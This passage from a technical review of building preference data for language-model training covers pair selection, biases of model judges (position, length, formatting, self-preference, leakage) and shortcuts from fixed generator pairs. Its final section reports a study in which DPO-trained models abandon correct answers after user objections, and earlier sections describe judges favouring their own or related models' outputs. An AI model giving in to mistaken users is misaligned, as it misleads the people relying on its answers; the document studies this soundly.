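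Much of the improvement comes from AlpacaEval 2, where another language model judges the answers. Without that benchmark, the average gain is still about 8 points for DRTS and 2.5 for the UltraFeedback rule. A closer match to the judges' preferences, rather than better data, may therefore explain some of the improvement but not all of it.

Pairing the best response with the worst of 30 did no obvious harm here, apart from lowering the instruction-following score by 1.6 points, whereas Xiao and colleagues got poor results with the worst of 200. The worst answer from 30 different models may be a weak model's ordinary answer rather than a rare failure.

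Pairs from the two Qwen models gave the best results with DPO but by far the worst reward model, and their advantage shrank sharply with two other preference-training methods. Melikidze and colleagues blame the lack of variety in pairs that always come from the same two models. Curci and colleagues likewise saw an improvement when they drew on more models.

With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs gave better DPO results than 60,000 pairs picked at random. This saves judging but not writing, because all 30 models still have to answer every prompt. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, reduce that cost by selecting prompts before generating any responses. They group similar prompts, try a few from each group, and return more often to groups where the pairs score highly on this measure:

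$$\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x).$$

The measure is high when the current model considers the rejected response much more likely than the chosen one. The researchers report using about a third of the usual computation with no loss of performance. They argue that high-scoring pairs cause the largest updates. However, their derivation shows only that the update depends on the measure's gradient, not on its size, so the experiments are better evidence. The measure is also high when the label is wrong and the model's preference is right, so a developer who uses it should check the highest-scoring pairs before training on them.

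### How often judges agree with people

Agreement between a judge and one person can be low because people disagree with each other. Cui and colleagues asked three students to compare 400 pairs, with ties allowed, so random guessing would give 33% agreement. GPT-4 agreed with each student about 60% of the time, and the students agreed with one another 55% to 58% of the time. GPT-4 matched the students' majority verdict on 68.6% of pairs, while each student matched the majority of the other three judges, including GPT-4, on 60% to 63%. By this test, GPT-4 predicted the group's view at least as well as any of the students did.

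Judges that agree on average can still disagree about particular kinds of prompts. The researchers compared how often each judge preferred their trained model to a baseline on 266 pairs for which the students had a majority verdict.

| Test set | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 83.9% | 95.1% | 78.5% |
| Evol-Instruct | 57.1% | 59.6% | 68.1% |
| UltraChat | 61.0% | 73.5% | 46.3% |
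| Average | 67.3% | 76.1% | 64.3% |

GPT-4's average is only 3 points from the students', but its result is 11 points too low on one set and 15 too high on another. Each set had at most 100 pairs, so the exact differences are uncertain.

GPT-4 and the students mostly agreed about writing and factual questions but differed on coding, mathematics and logic, where GPT-4 judged the trained model more harshly. An expert then worked out the correct answers, and the results closely matched the students' verdicts. Current judges are far better at reasoning than the GPT-4 of 2023, and developers can often check such answers with a program, as in TeleChat2.

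Questions of taste are harder to automate. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict which version of a response people prefer when both contain advertising, or whether people consider them tied. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model was right 40.25% of the time when the advertising was labelled. Training on more than 23,000 rows of preference data built from people's choices raised this to 47.93%. The task is narrow and the model is small, but the result suggests that a judge may need examples of the preferences it is meant to predict.

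Judges also disagree with each other in specialised fields. For *FinRegQA-EU* (2026), three models each scored two answers to each of 2,134 questions about European financial regulation. All three preferred the same answer on 40.2% of the questions, compared with the 25% expected if each had picked at random with no ties. The developers kept a pair only if all three judges agreed and at least one scored the answers at least 1.5 points apart, which left 359 pairs, or 16.8%. This filter should remove many doubtful labels, but it can't remove errors that all three judges share.

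### Dividing the work between judges and people

Some developers divide the labelling by type of task. For the model in the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), a reward model scored the writing samples, while people built and labelled the pairs about following constraints. For the chosen responses in the safety pairs, the developers compared refusals written by people with refusals the model wrote when a system prompt instructed it to refuse, and adopted the latter. The same model therefore writes both responses in a pair, so a difference in authorship can't reveal which one is chosen.

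Another option is to have judges label every pair first and send only the doubtful ones to people. *FinRegQA-EU* discarded the 1,276 questions on which its judges were not unanimous. Experts could have reviewed these instead, which would have kept the harder questions in the dataset. It would also make sense for experts to check a random sample of the unanimous pairs, since that is the only way to find mistakes all the judges make.

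Careful selection could also make an all-human dataset more practical. Melikidze and colleagues got good results with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs, and software engineers labelled a similar number, 8,857, for HelpSteer3. But Melikidze and colleagues used a language model as the annotator. People's verdicts may be less consistent, so a human project might need more pairs or several verdicts on each.

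## Biases of language-model judges and their effect on training

Random mistakes by a judge weaken a dataset, but a consistent bias also teaches the trained model the judge's preference. If a judge favors long answers, it chooses them more often than their quality warrants, and the model learns to write longer answers. Collecting more labels does not average out this bias, just as it does not average out biases that annotators share.

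The best-documented biases concern a response's position in the judge's prompt, its length, its formatting and style, and which model wrote it.

### How a small bonus decides a close pair

Suppose a judge scores answers to the missed-dose question from 0 to 10, and its scores include an unintended bonus of half a point for every 100 words.

| Answer | Deserved score | Words | Length bonus | Judge's score |
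|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist advice | 8.0 | 40 | 0.2 | 8.2 |
| The same advice with filler | 7.7 | 140 | 0.7 | 8.4 |
| Dangerous answer with filler | 3.0 | 140 | 0.7 | 3.7 |

The filler makes the second answer 0.3 points worse but adds a 0.5-point bonus, so the answer scores higher than the version without filler. The dangerous answer gets the same bonus but still scores much lower.

Real judges are less predictable than this. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, put the bias into the Bradley-Terry model. If one response is better than another by $\delta$, and the judge has a bias of $b$ in its favour, the judge picks it with probability $\sigma(\delta + b)$. Here is what a bias of 0.5 towards the longer response would do when the shorter one is better:

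| Advantage of the shorter response | Judge picks the longer one, no bias | Judge picks the longer one, bias of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45% | 57% |
| 1 | 27% | 38% |
| 3 | 5% | 8% |

The worse response becomes the usual winner only in the first row. Requiring a minimum gap between the scores, such as TeleChat2's 2 points, therefore protects most labels from a small bias.

Many pipelines also use the judge's scores to select two responses out of several, so the judge's biases affect which responses are paired. If four answers are equally good, even a tiny length bonus gives the longest one the top score and the shortest one the bottom score. Training on those two teaches the model only to write longer answers.

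*MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared how language-model judges and people evaluated spoken conversations. The judges agreed with people when one response was clearly better or the criteria were explicit, but they showed position and length biases.

### Position

Researchers measure position bias by showing a judge the same two responses in both orders. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) did this with 12 judges and 2,205 pairs in seven languages. Human annotators had already compared each pair on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, with ties allowed.

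On average, the judges picked whichever response came first in both orders 15.0% of the time, and whichever came second 4.2% of the time. They leaned towards the first position on all five criteria, most strongly on relevance. The judges differed greatly:

| Judge | First position won both times | Second position won both times | Same verdict in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.7% | 3.5% | 31.1% |
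| GPT-4o-mini | 22.1% | 6.7% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.9% | 5.7% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 6.1% | 83.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2% | 1.1% | 86.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.2% | 3.3% | 87.4% |

GPT-5 slightly favored the response shown second. Qwen3-32B had almost no position bias on average, yet it changed nearly a third of its verdicts when the responses swapped places, often from a tie to a winner or the reverse. A judge can therefore look unbiased on average and still give unstable labels.

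Putting the responses in random order stops the model from learning anything systematic from the bias, but it leaves noise in the labels. The average judge in this study chose the same position in both orders 19% of the time, and random ordering would make the winner in those cases random. Judging each pair in both orders and keeping only the pairs where the same response wins both times removes these cases, but it takes twice as many judgments. Scoring one response at a time, which gave the best results in *AIR*, avoids the problem because there is no first position.

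Judging each pair in both orders does not correct for a judge's other biases. A judge that favors long responses can pick the longer one in both orders, so a consistent verdict can still depend on length.

### Length

People also tend to prefer longer answers, often because those answers contain more information. A judge that picks the longer response 65% of the time may therefore be right to do so. Comparing its choices with people's choices on the same pairs helps show whether it favors length too much.

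Mikhailov and colleagues found that language-model judges picked the longer response in 64.9% of comparisons, while people picked it in 60.2%. Ten of the 12 judges preferred longer responses more strongly than people did. The gap was 11.3 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini, 6.6 for Claude Sonnet 4, 3.7 for GPT-5 and 2.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In ratings of overall quality, the gap between judges and people disappeared when the two responses differed in length by less than 25%, and reached 9.1 points when one was at least twice as long as the other.

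When annotators called a comparison a tie but a judge picked a winner, the judge picked the longer response 68.7% of the time. These pairs are the closest in quality, so even a slight bias toward length can decide the judge's choice. In some of these ties, the longer response may actually have been slightly better, since only one annotator labelled each pair before a reviewer checked it.

Responses that naturally differ in length also differ in content, so editing the responses gives a cleaner test of bias. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark JudgeBiasBench from human-labelled pairs in HelpSteer3-Preference. They used a language model to add an irrelevant feature, such as extra length, to the rejected response and remove it from the chosen one. A stronger model then checked that the chosen response was still better. To test for position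 bias, they only swapped the order of the responses.

They counted how many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong after the change. Because the judge had got these pairs right before, the new errors show bias rather than ignorance. For example, a judge is biased if it knows whether two tablets are safe but changes its verdict because of bold type.

| Judge | Length | Formatting | Assertive tone | Position |
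|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% | 35.3% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 22.4% | 17.7% | 45.8% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 10.3% | 9.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0% | 12.2% | 9.0% | 25.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 5.9% | 9.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama, 8B) | 15.5% | 20.4% | 6.3% | – |

The last row is a reward model that scores one response at a time, so position doesn't apply.

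These percentages overstate the bias of the better judges, because some verdicts change for other reasons and the measure doesn't count changes in the opposite direction. Across all 12 features in the benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong on 384 of 4,504 pairs and from wrong to right on 291, so its accuracy fell by only about 2 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo went from right to wrong on 1,087 pairs and from wrong to right on only 118, which indicates a strong bias.

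Judges do not always prefer longer responses. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most models favoured longer responses, but Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise ones. In the seven-language study, however, the same model picked long responses more often than people did. The difference probably depends on what the extra words contain. Claude Sonnet 4 marked down answers padded with filler but still preferred complete answers to shortened ones, and in ordinary pairs the longer answer usually does contain something more.

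Developers can also overcorrect for the bias toward long answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that several newer reward models, trained on data curated to remove that bias, penalise length and sometimes score a concise wrong answer above a longer correct one. For the missed-dose question, such a model might score "Yes, take two" above a full explanation of why not to.

### Formatting and tone

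Formatting affected Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Skywork reward model more than length did. Headings and bold type often accompany careful answers, so judges may learn to associate them with quality.

A confident tone matters most where a good answer has to be cautious. The pharmacist advice begins "Generally no", while a dangerous answer could begin "Definitely yes". Most strong judges are fairly robust to it, but some models fine-tuned specifically for judging are not. Prometheus 7B reversed 68.4% of its correct verdicts when the wrong answer sounded more certain. It reversed 62.5% when the wrong answer cited an authority, compared with 3.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

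A judge's accuracy on ordinary pairs is a poor guide to this kind of weakness. Zhou and colleagues tested two 8-billion-parameter reward models that each judged about 83% of the unedited pairs correctly. After the edits, one reversed 11.4% of its correct verdicts and the other 23.3%.

### The judge's own writing

A strong model acting as a judge should often pick its own answers, because they are often better. Counting how often it picks them is therefore not enough to show that it favors its own writing.

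Chen and colleagues measure a judge's self-preference by taking how often it prefers its own answers and subtracting how often a panel of other models prefers them. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 52.3% of the time, while a panel of three other models preferred the Qwen answers 54.5% of the time. Qwen's self-preference was therefore −2.2 percentage points, even though it chose its own answers more than half the time. On 100 pairs that people also compared, the panel agreed with them 74% of the time, so it is a usable but imperfect reference.

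By this measure, self-preference was 2.1 points for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and 41.7 points for the half-billion-parameter version. Chen and colleagues sensibly recommend using larger models as judges, but the smaller model's score may not show self-preference at all. Suppose a weak model's answers deserve to win 5% of the time. If the model can't tell good answers from bad ones and guesses, it will pick its own half the time, and the test will report a bias of 45 points even though the judge has no preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that a judge's uncertainty accounts for almost 90% of the self-preference that such tests measure.

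Mikhailov and colleagues used a stricter comparison, calculating how much more often a judge picked responses from its own model family than people did, then subtracting the same figure for six unrelated judges. Nine of 12 combinations of judge and related model still showed a self-preference of 5.2 to 11.0 points. Judges did not always favour their own family, however. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own responses by 10.0 points but disfavoured GPT-4's by 7.0, and Llama 3.3 70B slightly disfavoured its own. The average effect was largest for overall quality (5.7 points) and naturalness (5.3), and smallest for safety (1.7). Judging against a narrow standard may therefore produce less self-preference than asking which answer is better overall.

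Chae and colleagues removed writing style from the test. Ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose sets of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. All ten then rated the sets from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had chosen them. Seven gave their own sets higher average ratings, but the sets that models rated highly among their own also tended to get high ratings from the other models. After the researchers adjusted for this and left out two judges that gave nearly every set the same rating, the average self-preference was 0.003 points.

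In a second test, they told the judges who had supposedly made each set. Sets labelled "your own selection" averaged about 4.9 and those labelled "another language model" about 4.5, regardless of who had actually made them. Developers should therefore remove model names from anything the judge sees. The experiment contained no prose, so it doesn't show that judges are neutral about their own writing. Style seems to be one of the main causes of self-preference. When Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both sets of answers in one style, the self-preference of an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points.

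### Models related to the judge

A judge can also favour a model that was trained on its outputs. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a small student model on each set of answers, then used the three large models to judge the students against one another.

Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The leakage score is the average of this excess for the two judges, each rating its own student. Both judges see the same answers, so the excess can't come from the student's real quality.

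With Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini and 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, but −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The bias is therefore common but not universal. For GPT-4o and Gemini, it also depended on how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data:

| Relationship | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had learned from the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
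| Same family, recent versions | 8.9% |
| Same family, older versions as judges | 2.8% |

The judges could not reliably identify their students' answers when asked, but a small classifier picked the right student out of three 82.4% of the time. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers to remove stylistic habits cut the score for the GPT and Gemini students from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting habits cut it to 9.8%. The students had apparently picked up habits that the judges reward without identifying where those habits came from.

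### From biased labels to biased models

Those students learned by imitating the large models' text. Li and colleagues also tested whether a judge's preferences can pass to a model through labels alone, which matters more for preference pairs. They first trained the student on answers written by people. They then used GPT-4o and Gemini only to compare existing responses, and trained the student on each judge's verdicts with DPO.

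Training on a judge's labels gave a leakage score of 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for imitating its text. The score for labels was 7.7% on Arena-Hard and 2.7% on AlpacaEval 2, where it was not much higher than the scores for GPT-4o and Llama, which showed no clear leakage. A student therefore seems to pick up some of a judge's taste from its labels, but far less than from its text. The experiment used one student and two judges, so the exact figure may not hold elsewhere.

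Even a small bias in the judge can inflate a result when the same model labels the training pairs and grades the trained model, as when GPT-4 labels UltraFeedback and grades AlpacaEval 2. Grading with an unrelated model, or adding tests with checkable answers, would show how much of the gain remains.

An experiment with a deliberately added bias gives clearer evidence that DPO can amplify a preference annotators share. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) signed every response in UltraFeedback with a first name associated with a gender and a race. Sixty simulated annotators, each with a built-in preference for certain names, then compared the responses. The average preference was about 1 on the Bradley-Terry scale, so a typical annotator would pick the response with the favoured kind of name in 73% of comparisons between equally good responses. The model used both kinds of name equally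 often before DPO, but used the favoured kind with a probability of 0.96 afterwards.

These annotators were not language models, but the DPO loss is the same no matter who or what gave the labels. The labels leaned 73 to 27 and the trained model leaned 96 to 4, so training amplified the bias. The ratio formula predicts such amplification whenever $\beta$ is below 1.

Ferrara and colleagues correct for the bias inside the loss:

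$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)] + b\big).$$

The term $b$ equals the annotator's estimated bias $\theta$ if only the chosen response has the favoured feature, $-\theta$ if only the rejected one has it, and 0 otherwise. If $\theta$ is 1, a pair in which the response with the favoured name was chosen starts training with a gradient weight of 0.27 instead of 0.50, because the bias already explains part of the verdict. A pair in which it was rejected starts with 0.73.

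The correction removed 81% to 95% of the shift towards the favoured names. On MultiPref, with real annotators, DPO made answers longer, and the correction removed about half of the increase. Ferrara and colleagues did not try the correction on labels from language models.

The developer has to choose in advance which feature to correct for, and the correction can't show whether that choice was right. Ferrara and colleagues prove that two explanations would fit the labels equally well: the feature makes responses better, or every annotator shares the same bias towards it. Likewise, if all the judges in a group prefer long answers, their verdicts alone can't show whether the length made the answers better.

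### Olmo 3's length limit

Olmo 3's developers filtered the pairs to address length differences between responses. In a fifth of the pairs judged by GPT-4.1, the chosen response was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. In a fifth of the pairs that matched a large model's answer with a small model's, the difference was at least 564 tokens. No judge had labelled the second group, so judge bias can't explain its length difference.

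For ordinary chat and multi-turn conversations, a length filter kept only pairs whose responses differed by at most 100 tokens. The filter was not applied to other subjects, since longer answers can help with reasoning.

The limit made the trained model's answers much shorter, but it also lowered scores on tests where longer answers help, such as the mathematics benchmarks AIME and MATH. In informal trials, the developers almost always preferred the shorter model, so they accepted the lower scores. During reinforcement learning, the model with the length limit improved more steadily and ended up better than one that had started with higher scores but no limit. The developers suggest that concise answers made better use of the 8,000 tokens allowed per response in that stage, at least for the 7-billion-parameter model, but they did not test this explanation separately.

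A fixed limit on the difference in token count is crude because it ignores the overall length of the answers. It keeps a pair of 50 and 140 tokens, in which one answer is almost three times as long as the other, and drops a pair of 1,000 and 1,110 tokens, which are nearly equal in length. LLM-jp-4's limit, a length ratio of 1.5, would drop the first pair and keep the second. Either rule can also discard a pair in which the longer answer is better because it is more complete, such as a full answer about the missed dose paired with one that leaves out the next step.

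### Using several judges

Combining judges helps if their biases point in different directions. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had ten models judge one another's answers to Arena-Hard prompts. Compared with the other judges' ratings, GPT-4o rated its own answers 38% lower and GLM-4-Flash rated its own 90% higher. The researchers trained a small network to move each judge's ratings towards the group's consensus. On a separate set of 100 prompts, this raised the average correlation with human rankings from 0.65 to 0.81. The method ranks whole models instead of labelling individual pairs, but a varied group of judges can clearly dilute self-preference.

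Length bias is harder to correct because most judges share it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method could reinforce a bias shared by most judges. Mikhailov and colleagues found many shared errors. Their five best judges agreed with one another more than with people (Cohen's kappa of 0.46 against 0.28). On 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the human annotator disagreed. In more than half of those cases, the judges picked a winner where the annotator saw a tie.

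A majority vote of these five scored 48.9 on a measure of agreement with people that gives equal weight to wins for either response and ties. The best single judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 49.4, and a vote of all 12 scored only 45.7. Picking judges from different companies might not help much either, because judges from the same family agreed with one another barely more than unrelated judges did.

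A unanimous verdict is weaker evidence than it seems, because five judges that share a bias toward long answers can all overrate the same padded response.

### Instructions, explanations and retraining

Asking a judge to be fair does little to reduce its bias. Li and colleagues collected human-labelled pairs in which one response came from a model that had learned from GPT-4's family of models, then used GPT-4 as the judge. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly picked the related model's response than it wrongly picked the other response.

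| Remedy | Difference between the error rates (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Changed prompt | 18.3 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 15.6 |
| Paraphrased responses | 18.7 |
| Scores adjusted using a separate set of examples | 7.3 |

Only the last remedy made a large difference. Another method of adjusting the scores, which Li and colleagues call auto-calibration, slightly increased the bias (20.7).

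Biased verdicts are hard to spot from a judge's explanation alone. Mikhailov and colleagues showed people the explanations that judges gave, without the responses, and asked which response each explanation favoured. When the judge's verdict was wrong, 87% of the explanations supported that verdict and only 2% supported the right one.

Developers can also retrain the judge. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o write extra rejected responses that combined a subtle mistake with a tempting feature, such as a confident tone. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to pick the chosen response over these. After this training, their edits reversed 10.8% of the judge's correct verdicts, down from 26.9%. The same training without the extra responses reduced the share only to 20.7%.

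The retrained judge did slightly worse on general tests than the one trained without the extra responses. It scored 49.7 rather than 53.4 on JudgeBench and 59.3 rather than 61.8 on RM-Bench, with smaller losses on two other tests. Zhou and colleagues describe general ability as largely preserved, which is fair for some of the tests but overstates the JudgeBench result.

The judge may also have overcorrected. Before training, adding the tempting features to the rejected responses lowered its accuracy from 71.8% to 61.4%. After training, adding them raised its accuracy from 72.1% to 77.4%. A judge that ignored the features would score about the same with and without them. In the extra training examples, the features appeared only in rejected responses, so the judge probably learned to count them against an answer. The edited pairs had also passed a check that the better response was still clear,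 which could explain part of the rise.

As with refusals, the remedy would be to include some opposite pairs in the judge's training data, where the correct answer is long, well formatted or confident and the wrong one is short, plain or hesitant.

### Checking labels against people

Because language-model judges share biases, developers need evidence from outside the group of judges. One source is controlled editing, in which developers add filler to an answer without changing its content and check whether the verdict changes. This method costs little and needs no human labels, but it finds only the biases that someone thinks to test.

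The other source is a sample of human verdicts on the same pairs. Overall agreement can hide a bias, since a judge could agree with people on 75% of pairs and still favour longer responses in the rest. It is more useful to count how often the judge and the annotators each picked the longer response, the one with more formatting, or the one from a related model. Annotators are also biased towards length and confidence, so their verdicts are an imperfect standard.

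The sample also has to be large enough to detect the bias. With 400 random pairs, an estimate of how often a judge picks the longer response has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, roughly the size of the average length bias that Mikhailov and colleagues found. Developers can use annotators' time better by focusing on pairs with close scores and very different lengths, where length bias is most likely to have determined the label.

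## Biases from the models that write the responses

When one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, any difference in their habits, such as how often they use bullet points, appears throughout the dataset. DPO cannot separate these accidental differences from the intended one, so it can train a model to pick up those habits. Better judging can't fix this, because it can happen even when every label is correct.

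### How well a feature predicts the label

Curci and colleagues derived a formula for how much a single feature gives away. Let $p_c$ be the share of the chosen model's responses that have the feature, and $p_r$ the share of the rejected model's. Imagine a guesser who sees only whether each response has it. If exactly one response does, the guesser picks that one as the chosen response. If both or neither do, the guesser tosses a coin. When the two models write independently, the guesser is right with probability

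$$p_c(1-p_r) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[p_c\,p_r + (1-p_c)(1-p_r)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_c - p_r).$$

If the rejected model shows the feature more often, the guesser should pick the response without it. The guesser's accuracy is therefore one half plus half the absolute difference between the two models' rates.

Suppose the chosen model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the rejected model in 30%.

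| Which responses have bullet points | Share of pairs | Guesses that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Only the chosen one | 56% | All |
| Both | 24% | Half |
| Neither | 14% | Half |
| Only the rejected one | 6% | None |

Bullet points alone predict the label 75% of the time (56 + 12 + 7). Collecting more pairs doesn't lower this figure, because it depends only on how often each of the two models uses bullet points.

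An overall rate can also hide the problem. Suppose the 80% and 30% apply to health questions, and the two models' rates are reversed on coding questions. With equal numbers of health and coding questions, both models use bullet points 55% of the time, and the formula gives 50%, no better than chance. But a language model can identify the topic from the prompt, and within each topic bullet points still predict the label 75% of the time.

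Using many models helps if each sometimes writes the chosen response and sometimes the rejected one. The formula then uses the average difference between the two rates, which is zero if the feature is unrelated to quality. But if stronger models tend to write longer answers, a judge who rightly prefers the stronger models will still choose longer responses on average.

### Testing one pair of models against many

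To test this, Curci and colleagues took the prompts of a dataset made for OLMo2-1B-SFT, a 1-billion-parameter model. Many models had written the original responses, and a judge had ranked them. The researchers replaced these with new responses from two models, always treating the larger model's answer as better, and repeated this with five pairs of models. Training on the original data raised OLMo2-1B-SFT's average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, from 38.75. Training on the two-model data changed that score by between −0.88 and +0.67 points, with a mean of −0.14 across the five pairs.

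The fixed pairs did contain shortcuts. When Qwen3-4B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones, the chosen response was longer in 82% of pairs, compared with 55% in the original data. Two pairs of OLMo 2 models had almost no length bias but also gave poor results, so the researchers looked at formatting. They described responses to school mathematics problems by 11 features, such as bold text and numbered lists, and trained a simple classifier to tell chosen from rejected. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random chosen response above a random rejected one, was 83% on one dataset and 100% on another, which they had picked as an extreme case.

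During training, the models also learned to rank the fixed-pair responses correctly about 27 percentage points more often than the original ones, without a matching gain on benchmarks. Curci and colleagues take this as a sign that the models exploited shortcuts, but a wide quality gap would also make pairs easy to rank. They did not retrain without the formatting differences, so they haven't shown that those differences caused the poor results.

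They tested the idea indirectly by adding more generators, still without a judge. The table shows the average gain on seven benchmarks, in points.

| Trained model | One pair (average of five) | Seven models | Nine models | Original data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 0.55 | 0.79 | 1.45 | 3.18 |
| Gemma2-2B-IT | 0.82 | 1.21 | 2.00 | 3.83 |
| Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 2.64 |
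| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.52 |
| Average | 0.42 | 0.65 | 1.01 | 2.54 |

Training on the nine-model data closed little more than a quarter of the gap with the original data, and the improvement came only from the instruction-following benchmark IFEval. On the other six benchmarks, the nine-model data did slightly worse than the single pairs (an average gain of 0.1 points against 0.2). The researchers had ranked the nine models partly by their IFEval scores, so the chosen responses may just have followed instructions better. The seven-model data is a cleaner test of variety because it reuses models from the single pairs and labels them by size, and it added only about 0.2 points. Variety seems to help a little, but the judge and the better responses in the original data probably matter more.

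### Why fixed pairs worked in other studies

These results seem to contradict Geng and colleagues, who found that pairs with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's answer as chosen and a 1.5-billion-parameter one's as rejected worked as well as the Tülu 3 data. The contrast is sharpest within the OLMo 2 family. Fixed pairs raised the score of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2-7B-SFT from 50.0 to 55.0 in Geng and colleagues' study but did not improve the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model in the other.

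The choice of generators can't explain all of this. Olmo 3's developers and Melikidze and colleagues both got large gains by pairing a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model with the 0.6-billion one, but the same two generators gave OLMo2-1B-SFT a gain of only 0.67 points. Differences in benchmarks don't explain it either. Geng and colleagues' average gain for Tülu-3-8B-SFT would still be over 4 points without AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark where fixed pairs do especially well.

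The remaining possible explanations are the trained model, the prompts and the training settings. Small models may rely more on shortcuts, or may be less able to learn what separates two good answers. Curci and colleagues found that fixed pairs caused severe damage at learning rates that worked for the original data, so they had to search for lower ones. Their larger models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, gained at most 1.8 points even from the original data, so those results don't settle whether model size matters. Training OLMo-2-7B-SFT and OLMo2-1B-SFT on identical pairs would settle that question.

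Labeling responses as chosen or rejected by which model wrote them also works for long reasoning. Lee and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer a 7-billion-parameter model's solutions to a 3-billion-parameter model's, without checking any answers. It improved about as much as when they used solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger model, and checked which were right. When they kept the 3-billion-parameter model for the rejected solutions and used larger models for the chosen ones, mathematics scores hardly changed, but science and coding scores rose.

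A dataset of responses from two models can therefore be very useful. But it can also have a harmful side effect even when benchmark scores are good, as one of the best-known datasets of this kind does.

### Giving in to mistaken users

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues measured how often models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one after the user objected. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly. Each objection took one of 11 forms, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Try again."

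The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model did so 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. Reinforcement learning left the rate at 33%.

Nothing in the preference data explicitly taught this. Only 4% of the 260,000 pairs came from conversations with more than one turn, and the user corrected a fact in only 11 of those. In all 11, both responses did what the user asked and differed only in quality. A judge model also checked the whole dataset for agreement with the user. When exactly one response endorsed a false belief, it was chosen only 10.6% of the time, so the visible content favoured correcting the user.

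The researchers then trained separately on the two main parts of the data. Training on the pairs judged by GPT-4.1, which had responses from many models, gave a rate of 21%. Training on the pairs from the 32-billion and 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen 3 models gave 38% (35% in the paper's main text). When the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected labels on the Qwen pairs, the rate fell to 0.6%. The same prompts and responses therefore moved the rate in opposite directions, depending only on which generator the labels favoured.

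Next they made new datasets from other pairs of generators and measured how often each generator itself gave in.

| Chosen model | Rejected model | Chosen model gives in | Rejected model gives in | Ratio | Trained model gives in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-0.6B | 13.6% | 0.6% | 23 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-4B | 13.6% | 6.7% | 2.0 | 29.8% |
| Llama 8B | Llama 1B | 44.9% | 24.2% | 1.9 | 22.2% |
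| OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 32B | 46.4% | 27.1% | 1.7 | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B | OLMo 2 7B | 27.1% | 46.4% | 0.6 | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-32B | 0.6% | 13.6% | 0.04 | 0.6% |

How often the chosen model gives in is a poor predictor of how much harm training on its responses does. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave in three times as often as Qwen3-32B, but training on its responses did less harm because the smaller Llama model it was paired with also gave in often. In the first row, the trained model gave in far more often than either generator. Similarly, the model trained to prefer three headings over two went on to write 81.

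The logarithm of the ratio accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the trained model's rate ($R^2$ = 0.76). The logarithm is a natural choice because, by the ratio formula, DPO's reward is the logarithm of how much more common a response is on the chosen side. But the six pairs that include Qwen3-0.6B, which almost never gave in, have by far the most extreme ratios. For the other ten, the published rates give an $R^2$ of only about 0.2. An extreme ratio is therefore a clear warning, but a ratio near 2 is of little use for predicting the size of the effect.

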